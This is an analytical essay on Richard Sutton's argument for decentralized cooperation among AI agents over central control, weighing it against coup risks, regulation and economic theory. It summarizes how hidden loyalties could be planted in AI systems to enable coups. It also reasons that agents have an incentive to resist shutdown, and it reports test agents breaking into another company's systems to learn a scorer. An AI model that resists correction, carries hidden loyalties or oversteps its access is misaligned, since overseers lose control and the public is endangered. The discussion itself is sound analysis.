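# Decentralized cooperation among AI agents as an alternative to central control

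## Richard Sutton's argument for cooperation over control

Decentralized cooperation is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for an arrangement in which agents with different goals deal with one another to mutual benefit, and no single authority sets their goals. An agent in this sense is any system, human or artificial, that acts over time in pursuit of goals, such as a shopkeeper or a program that negotiates purchases on its own initiative. Sutton holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can be safe for much the same reason that human economies are productive, which is that their members find it worthwhile to cooperate even though they want different things.

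Sutton contrasts decentralized cooperation with central control, in which one authority, or a few acting together, decides what AI systems may want or do, or who may build them. Many proposals for dealing with the dangers of AI involve some central control. Campaigners have asked laboratories to pause development, others want to cap the computing power used for AI, and a large research effort aims to build systems whose goals match human ones. Sutton considers the drive for control more dangerous than the machines themselves.

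### Sutton and his terms

Sutton is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto, with whom he wrote the field's standard textbook. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argued that AI advances through methods that scale with computation, and that researchers go wrong when they build in human knowledge instead. In July 2026, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. His political argument is a sideline to this work. He calls philosophy a hobby and has made his case for cooperation mostly in talks and interviews that were mainly about learning,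 so its premises are scattered across several sources.

Sutton's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Reward is a number that marks how well things went after each action. The program's designer decides what earns it, such as winning a game of Go. *Reward is enough*, a paper Sutton wrote with three co-authors and discussed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), suggests that the pursuit of total reward may be enough to explain intelligence.

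A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, and human experts then tune it. In ordinary use its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed. Sutton denies that such a system has goals. As 金 (2026) recounts his reasoning in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, a Chinese-language report, the model learns to behave as people do, and without a reward it cannot judge whether it has behaved well. His denial is open to dispute, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models too. His argument for cooperation concerns agents that have goals, and he expects them to come from a different line of research.

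Alignment means making an AI system's goals match those of the people it serves or affects. This definition obscures the possibility that these two groups want opposite things, and Sutton's argument relies heavily on that possibility.

### Why the goals of learning agents would differ

Sutton expects future agents to learn as animals do, from their own experience while they work, and this gives him a reason to expect variety. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes the design he presented in Shanghai in July 2026. The agent learns only from its actions, observations and reward, and it sets its own sub-problems, the intermediate aims it practises along the way, much as an infant crawls to a toy, tires of it and moves on to the next. What an agent finds worth pursuing then depends on what it has met, and no two agents meet the same things. Javed gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's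 *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview with both men. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Even the two largest systems in existence could not model each other, because they would be equally complex, so no system could learn everything and there would always be several, each learning from its own experience. Asked whether success would mean a single mind, Sutton answered that there would be a single design and many minds.

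This ensures that agents differ in what they know and in their intermediate aims. It is less clear that they will differ in what they ultimately want, because the reward comes from outside the learning process, from whoever builds or owns the agent. A thousand delivery robots with the same reward could each learn a different city and still all want the same thing. Sutton also says in that interview that digital minds will be easy to copy, and that people will copy a trained agent and let it keep learning instead of starting from scratch each time. His view therefore allows for large groups of agents with identical goals. A stronger reason to expect different goals is that many people and firms, who already disagree, will build agents for their own purposes.

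### The argument in five steps

As it emerges from the talks, the argument runs as follows.

1. No goal is common to everyone. People disagree about how the world should go, and there is no agreed answer to the question of which goals an AI system ought to have.
2. Economies work all the same. Their members want different things, and they trade, divide labour and keep agreements without first settling on a purpose.
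3. Cooperation of this kind is the source of most of what is good in the world.
4. Calls to control AI resemble calls to control people, and both rest on fear.
5. Therefore people should seek cooperation with AI agents, and among them, in preference to central control, and should build it into institutions: lasting sets of rules, with some means of enforcement, that shape how agents deal with one another.

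Sutton's argument rests mainly on his claims about disagreement and economies. Together they undermine an assumption behind much of the worry about AI, that a capable system is a threat simply because its goals differ from those of the people around it. A baker's goals differ from those of his customers, and they still get bread from him every morning. People with different goals could not live together in cities if those differences were enough to cause conflict.

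The claim about fear is weaker. A proposal motivated by fear may still be sensible, as buying fire insurance is. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award before Sutton did, have both warned of the dangers of unregulated AI, and Bengio has specifically warned that agents built to preserve themselves could be catastrophic. Sutton thinks such concerns are overblown. He may be right, but settling the question requires evidence about the machines, which a resemblance between two kinds of political speech doesn't provide.

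Sutton's conclusion also needs a premise that the list omits. Economies work because each member has something others want, loses something if others refuse to deal with them, and cannot simply take what they want from all the rest. The success of economies is evidence about AI only if AI agents and people stand in roughly the same relation to one another.

### From Toronto to Shanghai

Sutton's argument has grown over the years and its target has changed; in 2023 it was alignment. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, by Rifat, describes a session that year at a Schwartz Reisman Institute conference in Toronto, where Sutton appeared with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. Sutton asked whose values AI was supposed to match and who had the authority to define them, and he thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. People freely pursue diverse aims and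 manage to live together, though their values never match perfectly, and he saw no reason why AI agents with similar freedom must come into conflict with humans. He suggested that people might come to regard some of these agents more as citizens than as tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical.

That last point is a moral claim, independent of the claim about safety, since it might be wrong to enslave a mind and also dangerous to free it. Agüera y Arcas agreed that who decides is a hard question. He also gave Sutton some support on safety, saying that history contains virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is surprising, because human hunting and farming have wiped out many species, though much of the destruction was careless rather than deliberate.

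By May 2025 Sutton had broadened his criticism from alignment to central control in general. He made the argument at Upper Bound, the annual Edmonton conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), which he serves as chief scientific advisor. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the talk as his first large public presentation after the Turing Award. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he compared tariffs, economic sanctions, and calls to control what people may say with letters asking for a pause in AI, efforts to align AI systems with people's goals, limits on computing power, and general appeals to "safety". He found the arguments for controlling people and AI "eerily similar" and recommended decentralized cooperation in both cases. In *The future of AI*, the abstract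 of a talk at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles, Sutton writes that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that "in both cases we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety".

How persuasive the parallel is depends on a listener's view of the human cases. Someone who dislikes tariffs and speech codes will dislike controls on AI too, while someone who thinks sanctions against an aggressor are sometimes right will conclude that controls on AI are sometimes right. The parallel shows that the two debates have the same form. This helps Sutton somewhat, because people who distrust central power over citizens have to explain why they welcome it over machines, though they may be able to do so.

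Sutton gave his fullest reasons against control in a lecture at the National University of Singapore (NUS) on 6 June 2025. In the discussion that followed, reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the moderator, Bryan Low, raised the view that safety requires developers to work behind closed doors. Sutton replied that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He argued that in the long run control would stifle cooperation, which he called "the source of all that is good in the world", and divide parties who are well able to coexist. The authorities in charge, he said, might also take too much power and abuse it, or merely add friction to everyone's life.

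In the Singapore lecture, Sutton also proposed changing the world AI systems live in, rather than the systems themselves, so that they would naturally cooperate. His working model was the Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023 and which gives away all its research so that no country can dominate the results. The institute illustrates how knowledge can spread without a central owner, but it is a weaker model of cooperation among agents with different goals, since its researchers presumably want much the same thing.

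Sutton emphasized institutions in his speech at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai on 11 September 2025. The most detailed account is in Chinese, by 李 (2025), in *外滩大会:图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿提出AI正进入“经验时代”*. Sutton argued that societies of agents should work as human economies and the natural world do, with many goals coexisting to everyone's benefit. He said that language and money give humans an exceptional capacity to cooperate, and that markets and governments both encourage cooperation and punish those who damage it. In his view, forcing alignment on AI or centrally restraining its development expresses a distrust that divides the world into us and them. He asked his audience to support institutionalized cooperation. The Shanghai government's English report of the speech, *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), adds that he presented decentralized cooperation as a sturdier alternative to a common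 purpose. It also reports that his principles of realistic forecasting included the flow of power to the most intelligent agents, which is hard to reconcile with a market of rough equals.

Sutton also said in Shanghai that certain people and organisations exaggerate the fear of AI because they gain from it. Some may, but those who sell AI or raise money to build it gain from public calm. His claim is therefore a reason to check what both the fearful and the hopeful say.

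Sutton said less about politics in 2026. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he spoke almost entirely about learning from experience. 金 reports his political remarks in a single passage, in which Sutton sees both excessive hype and excessive panic in the market, and the industry is urged towards multilateral cooperation and mutual benefit. This is thin evidence of his present view, because multilateral cooperation usually means cooperation among countries or companies, and the passage does not discuss what AI agents should be free to want. Two days later, in the interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he said that wider knowledge of frontier research lowers the risk of misuse, but conceded that a company like Oak Lab needs patents to protect some core techniques for a time. He also described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project of Openmind and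 a Chinese firm, which treats robots as individuals with room to grow so that they may one day join human society and serve it. "Serve" is the interviewer's Chinese rendering, but it describes a rather different role from the citizens he spoke of in 2023.

### What Sutton concedes

In Sutton's account, cooperation depends on favourable conditions, and he does not claim that these arise by themselves. He told the Edmonton audience that humans often "suck" at cooperating, and in Singapore he acknowledged that agents who grow up where cooperation does not benefit them will not cooperate.

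Sutton's most consequential concession is his remark about markets and governments. A government that punishes cheats is a central authority, so he cannot be arguing against central authority as such. The most charitable reading is that he accepts an authority that polices how agents deal with one another but rejects one that dictates what they should want. A court, for example, enforces contracts without telling the parties what to want. On this reading, he would accept a good deal of AI regulation in principle, such as a law against fraud by artificial agents or one that makes a company pay for the harm its agents do.

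The reading does not fit everything Sutton says, however. He names sanctions as an example of the control he dislikes, yet they are among the main ways states punish one another for breaking rules without going to war. Somebody has to decide whether a penalty protects cooperation or is mere domination. Sutton offers no test for this, and one is needed, since almost every advocate of a restriction on AI would claim to be protecting cooperation.

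Sutton also makes an exception for some machines, saying in Toronto that not every AI system should be free to set its own goals and that self-driving vehicles should remain tools. Rifat reports no criterion for deciding which systems are tools, but two seem possible. If a car is a tool because its job is narrow, then a general-purpose agent qualifies for freedom however much damage it could do. If a car is a tool because its mistakes can kill bystanders, then the exception grows as systems become more capable, and the powerful agents that Sutton most wants to free are the first it covers.

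### Three things called control

Sutton uses the word "control" for different kinds of power. A developer has control over its model, a state may have control over who is allowed to build which AI systems, and a group may use AI to gain control over society. His examples include more than one of these kinds, and an argument against one kind does not necessarily apply to the others.

Alignment concerns the developer's control over its model, from choosing the training data, reward and rules to correcting the result or switching it off. Sutton objects partly because he thinks this control creates hostility. In an IBM interview, *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he compares AI systems to children, whom parents guide and teach without treating them as machines in need of control, and he warns that systems treated as adversaries may have every reason to resist. Yet raising a child also shapes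 its goals, perhaps more thoroughly than anything else people do to one another. Parents who model fairness and consideration hope that the child will adopt these values, and Sutton hopes that AI will learn human values in the same way. He therefore objects to the method of alignment at least as much as to its aim.

Developers cannot avoid shaping goals, because somebody has to choose the reward from which a learning agent starts. Decentralized cooperation rules out a single authority that chooses for all agents, but alignment does not require one. If a hundred firms each align their systems with their own customers' wishes, the result is a population of agents with many different goals, which is where Sutton's argument begins. Alignment becomes central control only when one party's choice of values binds everybody.

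Limits on computing power concern state control over AI development, and pause letters mostly do too. A letter binds nobody, but governments or a pact among the leading firms would have to enforce a halt on every developer. The comparison with tariffs and sanctions fits well here, because a limit on computing power is often a limit on trade. Sutton's complaint in Singapore also concerns this kind of control. He said that AI institutes in some countries have to sign non-disclosure forms meant to keep their work from particular foreign states. These measures don't settle what agents should want, since a developer under a cap can still build agents with any goals, and those agents can bargain freely. The observation that economies thrive on diverse goals therefore does little to refute a cap. Economies routinely license explosives and medicines and still function. Better objections are the harm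 to research and the risk that the authority will abuse its position, and both depend on the particular authority and limit.

Sutton names the appeal to "safety" alongside these examples. The term covers all of the measures above and also the engineering that keeps a self-driving car on the road, which he does not object to.

None of Sutton's examples proposes control over society. He fears the other kinds of control will lead to it, and warns that central authorities will grow authoritarian. Many of the people whose letters he criticises share this fear but draw the opposite conclusion. A state with sole power to decide who may build AI could use that power against its citizens. But a company whose obedient systems were far better than everyone else's could do the same without any state's permission, and a limit on development is one of the few measures that might stop it in time.

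## Why central control of AI may be dangerous

Sutton warns that whoever controls AI will take too much power and abuse it, but he says little about how. Other writers have explained this in more detail. Besides abusing power, a single controller might make a mistake that every system then repeats, stifle experiment, or treat the machines as enemies and so turn them against people. Each of these dangers can arise without the others, so a controller that never abused its power could still make mistakes or hold back research.

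### Abuse of power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A dictator cannot arrest his opponents, collect taxes and run the railways by himself, and the soldiers, police and clerks who do this work for him can refuse, leak his plans or work badly. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not send their troops to storm the Russian parliament.

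Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, so that a ruler would no longer have to win those people over. An AI system will refuse an order only if somebody has built it to. A head of state could replace his staff, and eventually his army, with systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty to himself into systems he sells, so that military robots pass every safety test and later turn on the government that bought them. A few insiders in a company or a government could also keep for themselves systems that surpass humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public and hacking.

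They describe several routes to power from these starting points. In a military coup, the plotters could use armed machines that they already command, have secretly made loyal to themselves, or have hacked. An elected leader could instead gradually strip the courts and parliament of their power while using AI to watch opponents and sway voters. A group with a large enough lead could bypass the state's forces and build its own, using automated factories to make the weapons.

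Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. History supports the claim that rulers depend on their followers. The claim that machines could replace those followers is a forecast, since no government can yet staff an army or a tax office with AI alone. Sutton can't dismiss that possibility as remote, because in the 2025 IBM interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% within five years and 50% within fifteen.

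Courts, elections and divided command rely on people to restrain leaders. A general who must countersign an order, for example, can check the president only as long as the order needs a general. This weakens the reply from defenders of control that such restraints have kept some nuclear-armed states from becoming tyrannies for decades. The argument from abuse therefore has great force against any plan to put the strongest AI systems under a single command, such as merging a country's AI companies into one government project.

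This argument applies less to an authority that can only forbid things, such as an agency that caps computing power, because it has no robot army. But such an authority can easily start using its power to favour some groups over others. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes this happening in China in a 2025 essay for the International Monetary Fund. He writes that licences, credit and contracts now go first to politically reliable groups and that the authorities enforce competition law selectively, so firms spend money on political alliances that they could have spent on research.

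The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* fit awkwardly with Sutton's politics. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, which Sutton would presumably welcome. But they also want companies to enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for secret loyalties, and governments to oversee the leading AI projects more closely. To make a system that refuses to help with a coup, its developer has to shape its goals, which is alignment. Someone who shares Sutton's outlook might prefer to rely on free agents, who could refuse a tyrant as the Soviet commanders did. But those commanders had families in the country and would have had to live under the new regime, while an agent that merely pursues its own goals could just as easily accept the tyrant's offer.

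### The same mistake in every system

Even a well-intentioned controller can choose badly. Suppose ten companies each build an AI system, and each system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in its goals. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that all ten systems are flawed is one in ten billion. If an authority gives every system the same goals, that chance is 10%, and if those goals are flawed, no system with different goals is left to detect the flaw or compensate for it.

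The same arithmetic also supports the case for central control. When the ten systems have independent flaws, it is very unlikely that all of them go wrong, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%, compared with 10% when all ten share their goals. Whether variety is safer depends on what one bad system can do. Variety is safer if the other systems can contain it, as a market survives a fraudulent firm. But if one flawed system could overpower all the rest, a single design that many people have checked is safer, and Sutton's preference for many goals adds risk.

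Mistakes can also spread widely without a central authority. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals within hours. No government had ordered them all to use CrowdStrike. AI companies train their models on much the same text by similar methods, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the one-in-ten-billion figure above is far too low.

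The danger is also much smaller when AI systems share a prohibition rather than a goal. A badly drafted rule against breaking into other people's computers would prevent some useful work. But if every system must maximise the same flawed measure of human welfare, all of them will work towards the wrong goal.

### Stagnation

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought a central planner's hardest problem was collecting knowledge that only people on the spot have. Frey uses this idea to explain how the Soviet Union missed the computer revolution. The country had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and well-known economists, including Paul Samuelson, expected its economy to overtake America's soon. The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange thought computers could replace the market, which he considered obsolete. Nikita Khrushchev set out to build a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd,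 outside Moscow.

Zelenograd had enough scientists, but officials in Moscow directed its work. In California, inventors moved between start-ups and ran many experiments side by side. The Soviet planners could manage routine production, but when the technology was uncertain, they had no benchmark for judging a factory and therefore could not tell who was slacking.

The Soviet Union and the United States differed in so many ways that this comparison can't by itself show that central planning was to blame. Frey's other cases are better controlled. Japanese firms held shares in their suppliers and coordinated closely with them, and by 1980 a Japanese car worker was 17% more productive than an American one. According to the economist Edwin Mansfield, about two thirds of Japan's research spending went on improving processes, whereas American firms concentrated on products. These practices made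 Japan excellent at hardware but left it behind when software became the source of growth. Within the United States, Silicon Valley's competing firms did better than the more hierarchical firms along Route 128 in New England, though both regions had the same federal government.

Frey thinks central bureaucracies are good at catching up, because they can copy existing technology, while decentralized systems are good at the frontier, where nobody knows what will work. He places AI at the frontier. As evidence he cited the ARC test of abstract reasoning, on which large language models still scored only about 5% after growing ten-thousandfold in size between 2019 and 2024. But in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% on its original version for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. Both new training methods and greater size contributed to gains like this,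 so Frey may be right that AI needs new ideas, but a few very rich companies were able to supply them.

Advocates of control can reply more simply that they want to slow frontier development. To persuade them, Sutton would have to show that control slows the wrong things. He could point to safety research, which is itself frontier work because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. An authority that allowed only one method of making AI safe might block the discovery of a better one. That would be a more serious harm than the "sclerotic friction" he warned of in Singapore, according to NUS.

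### Hostility

Sutton thinks that AI systems might resent their regulators if people treat the systems as enemies. This would require an agent to notice how people treat it, remember, and behave differently as a result. A language model whose weights stay fixed in use can do little of this, although it may learn from its training text how people talk about controlling machines. The agents Sutton wants to build could do all of it, so his warning applies mostly to them.

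He supports this with a weak comparison to child-rearing. Kindness usually works on children because they are born with an evolved capacity for affection and a sense of fairness. A learning agent might have something similar, depending on its reward and history, but kind treatment would not automatically produce it.

An agent can also resist control without having a grievance. Whatever its goal, it will do worse at that goal if somebody switches it off or changes the goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, however well people treat it. Some recent misbehaviour looks more like this than like resentment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trust would not have prevented this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying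 mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Sutton's warning applies to some methods of control. Developers who lie to their systems, or penalise them for reporting their own mistakes, may well teach them to hide things. A limit that people explain and apply consistently need not have this effect, just as bank clerks do not usually resent having their tills counted.

### The case for limits

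The best argument for control applies even to AI with the right goals. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, write that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They believe that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they give this as the reason both for building more capable systems and for limiting how far those systems outstrip people.

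The argument is brief, but its reasoning seems to run as follows. People control a system only if they can tell when it is going wrong and correct it. Both become harder the further its abilities exceed theirs. Past some point, a good outcome depends entirely on the system's continued goodwill, which nobody can check any longer, so people have to set the limit before they reach that point.

Sutton observes that people with different goals live together well enough, but this does not address Altman and Brockman's worry, which is about a system that has the same goals as the people it serves. Markets do not help much either, because they rely on customers judging a product and going elsewhere if it is bad, and nobody can judge the work of a mind they do not understand. Sutton could reply that losing control would be no great loss. In Singapore he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development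 of the universe", and he expects power to flow to the most intelligent agents anyway. If that is his answer, the disagreement is about whether human control is worth having for its own sake, which no study of economies will settle.

OpenAI proposes two principles for shared standards. Limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people should change as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for these thresholds, and for the first one it would mainly assess whether people can still monitor the models.

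Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word. To calculate it, one averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then raises the base of the logarithm to that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure indicates a better model. The measure suits systems that learn to predict text and then stop learning, but it is poorly suited to Sutton's agents, which would keep improving after the test and whose skill would lie in acting rather than predicting words. If every laboratory relied on perplexity, they would all make the same error of missing any danger that it does not measure.

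OpenAI would gain if its rivals had to accept the limits it accepts, but those limits may still be needed. It matters more who would set them and who could overrule them, and the statement has little detail on either.

OpenAI's leaders warn against concentrated power, and Altman and Brockman count competition as a protection against it. According to Free Press Journal, Altman wrote in a September post that AI could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. In August, he told the podcaster David Senra that a handful of companies or people might come to control AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* commits the company both to a broad distribution of power and to systems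 that remain under human control.

These aims are compatible, but OpenAI tends to use "distribution" to mean access. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman emphasizes giving everyone access to powerful AI and does not present a range of competing providers as an alternative. Access is a weaker safeguard than ownership because the provider can raise the price, change the model or close an account, and people who all depend on the same provider are poorly placed to resist.

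### The controller Sutton fears and the rules that exist

No existing authority matches the unrestrained controller Sutton warns about. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is close to the opposite. The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

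Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a scheme with four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The government does not appoint the auditor, and there is no single method of testing. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which decentralizes responsibility for safety.

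The accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD came to the meeting without signing. Auditors have limited power to embarrass a company that can replace them. Sutton might also scrutinize the clause under which the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. Six dominant companies setting an industry's standards are a few parties acting together, and if the standards later became law, as the accord allows, they could keep newcomers out.

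The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. This gives the Commission central authority over a market of 27 countries, but it does not choose the goals of AI systems, and a provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028, so some American companies will be legally required to do part of what the accord leaves voluntary.

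Altman himself wants something closer to the controller Sutton fears. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development. A company that disliked the body's decisions might have no other country to move to, and a mistaken decision would apply everywhere. However, the body would control only the pace of development.

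AI companies could also restrain themselves voluntarily. According to *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is concerned about how fast AI advances, whereas OpenAI is concerned about how much smarter than people it becomes. Amodei promises in a post that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. This involves no central authority, but Anthropic alone decides whether to keep the promise.

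### Rules from many bodies

Under the definition used so far, rules that many separate bodies make and enforce do not count as central control unless those bodies act together. For the harder cases in between, it helps to ask whether anyone can overrule the authority and whether those it treats badly can go elsewhere. Under a single national AI project with military protection, the answer to both questions would be no. The European Commission does better on the first question than on the second, since courts can reverse its decisions but few large companies can afford to lose the European market. If it's cheaper to build one version of a model than two, a European rule may in effect govern users in Brazil who never voted for it.

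Several authorities can also correct one another. If Illinois adopts a foolish rule, other states can see the results and avoid it, which gives lawmakers a basis for comparison that Soviet planners lacked. Sutton should favor this arrangement, because it is decentralized cooperation among governments.

A patchwork of rules works poorly, however, against the danger that worries Altman and Brockman most, a single runaway system that could harm the whole world. The patchwork is a good way to learn when each mistake stays local, but against a global danger everyone's safety depends on the place with the weakest rules, and stricter rules elsewhere help little. The case for a common limit is therefore strongest for the few systems capable of that kind of harm. Countries have no comparable reason to adopt the same rules for most AI agents, such as a program that books flights or negotiates with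 suppliers.

### Concentration without control

Sutton's position would be much stronger if power over AI stayed dispersed whenever governments left it alone. The evidence for this is mixed, and some concentration has arisen without any regulator arranging it. In 2025 Frey reported that Microsoft, working closely with OpenAI, had about 70% of the commercial market for large language models, and that the chipmaker Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialised processors used to train them. The largest technology companies were also quietly buying stakes in promising start-ups.

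Competition can shrink a company's lead without help from an AI regulator, as it did with OpenAI's. In August 2026 Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, while The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. But Anthropic is also a very large company, and both companies need processors that are much harder to replace than a chatbot.

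Frey also cites work by the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who attribute rising concentration in American industry more to lobbying than to the natural advantages of size. They argue that established firms used extended patents and licensing rules to protect their position. This is good evidence for Sutton's view, since it suggests that requiring a licence to build AI could shield the companies that already have one from competition.

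Yet Frey's history also includes a case in which the state opened a market. American competition authorities pressed IBM to separate its software business from its hardware and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. In Frey's account, this kept any single company from controlling computing just before the commercial internet arrived, and the start-ups that beat Japan's giants depended on these interventions.

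Leaving AI alone would also do nothing about the hidden loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A company could plant them without any government's help, and customers testing the product separately might never find them. An inspector would need access to the company's models and training records to look for them, and a company with something to hide would not grant it unless somebody could force it to.

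## How agents with different goals gain from trade

Sutton's hope for cooperation depends on the claim that agents with different goals have something to offer one another. Trade is the clearest example, and economists have worked out when it leaves both sides better off. Their results support Sutton's claim that there are gains to be had, but are much less reassuring about how much of those gains would go to people.

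### Why differences create gains

Suppose two agents each hold ten hours on a computing cluster and ten hours of a delivery robot's time. One has a backlog of calculations and almost nothing to deliver, and the other has the opposite needs. If the first trades its robot hours for the second's computing hours, both get more of what they need, although nobody has produced anything new. Two agents with the same needs would have no reason to make this trade.

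*Skim the Manual*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's online book about cooperation between people and machines, illustrates the general rule with two players, Alice and Bob. One state of the world is "Pareto-preferred" to another if somebody likes it better and nobody likes it less. Alice and Bob can move to such a state by consent, even if they don't share a goal. Nobody has to measure whose gain is bigger, which may be impossible for two very different kinds of mind. If a plan helps Alice a great deal but harms Bob a little, Bob will resist it, and if he expects her to go ahead regardless, he has a reason to strike first.

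Some differences in goals leave little room for voluntary agreement. If an agent wants to cut down a forest and a person wants it left standing, only one can get what they want, unless the person can offer the agent something else it wants in exchange for leaving the forest alone. Sutton's comparison with city life draws on easier cases, since a baker doesn't care what his customers do with the bread.

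### Comparative advantage

Parties with different abilities can also gain from trade, even when one is better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage and trace it to David Ricardo's 1817 work on foreign trade.

Suppose an AI agent can write 12 reports or do 6 repairs in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or do 2 repairs. The agent is faster at both, but it can still gain by trading reports for the person's repairs, because it gives up 2 reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a report. Economists call what a producer gives up in this way the opportunity cost.

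Suppose that the person and the agent each work alone at first and split the hour evenly between repairs and reports. Once they trade, the person does only repairs and sells one to the agent for one report.

| | Working alone | Work done when they trade | What each has after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 6 reports, 3 repairs | 8 reports, 2 repairs | 7 reports, 3 repairs |
| Person | ½ report, 1 repair | 2 repairs | 1 report, 1 repair |
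| Together | 6½ reports, 4 repairs | 8 reports, 4 repairs | 8 reports, 4 repairs |

The agent ends up with one extra report and the person with half an extra report, though neither has worked longer. Any exchange rate between half a report and two reports per repair would benefit both. Below that range the person would be better off writing his own reports, and above it the agent would be better off doing its own repairs. The theory doesn't determine where in the range the rate will fall, and a stronger agent may well get the better rate.

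The gain comes from the difference between the two ratios. An agent that could write 12 reports or do 24 repairs would give up half a report for each repair, just as the person does, so the two would have no reason to trade. For the same reason, two exact copies of an agent gain nothing from each other in this way, which matters because Sutton expects people to copy trained agents freely. But copies might become different as they specialize. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* includes an argument that specialists acquire different knowledge and then different goals, because an agent can come to care about something for itself that it first pursued as a means. Similarly, evolution favoured parental care because it helped genes survive, but parents love their children for their own sake.

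### Prices and scattered knowledge

In the example, both sides know the terms on which they can gain, but in an economy of millions nobody does. This is the planner's problem, which Frey took from Hayek to explain the Soviet failure in computing. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) had in mind facts of a particular time and place, such as a half-empty cargo ship about to sail or a machine that stands idle this week. Such facts never reach a planner in usable form, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter.

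Hayek's solution was the price system. Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, which gives everyone who uses tin a reason to use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so other people economise on those. They all move in the right direction without being ordered to, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, what happened to the tin.

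Prices also guide people and agents to their comparative advantage. If a repair sells for one report, the person can earn 2 reports an hour from repairs and 1 from writing. The agent can earn 12 from writing and 6 from repairs. Each needs to know only the price and its own speed to choose the work that earns more.

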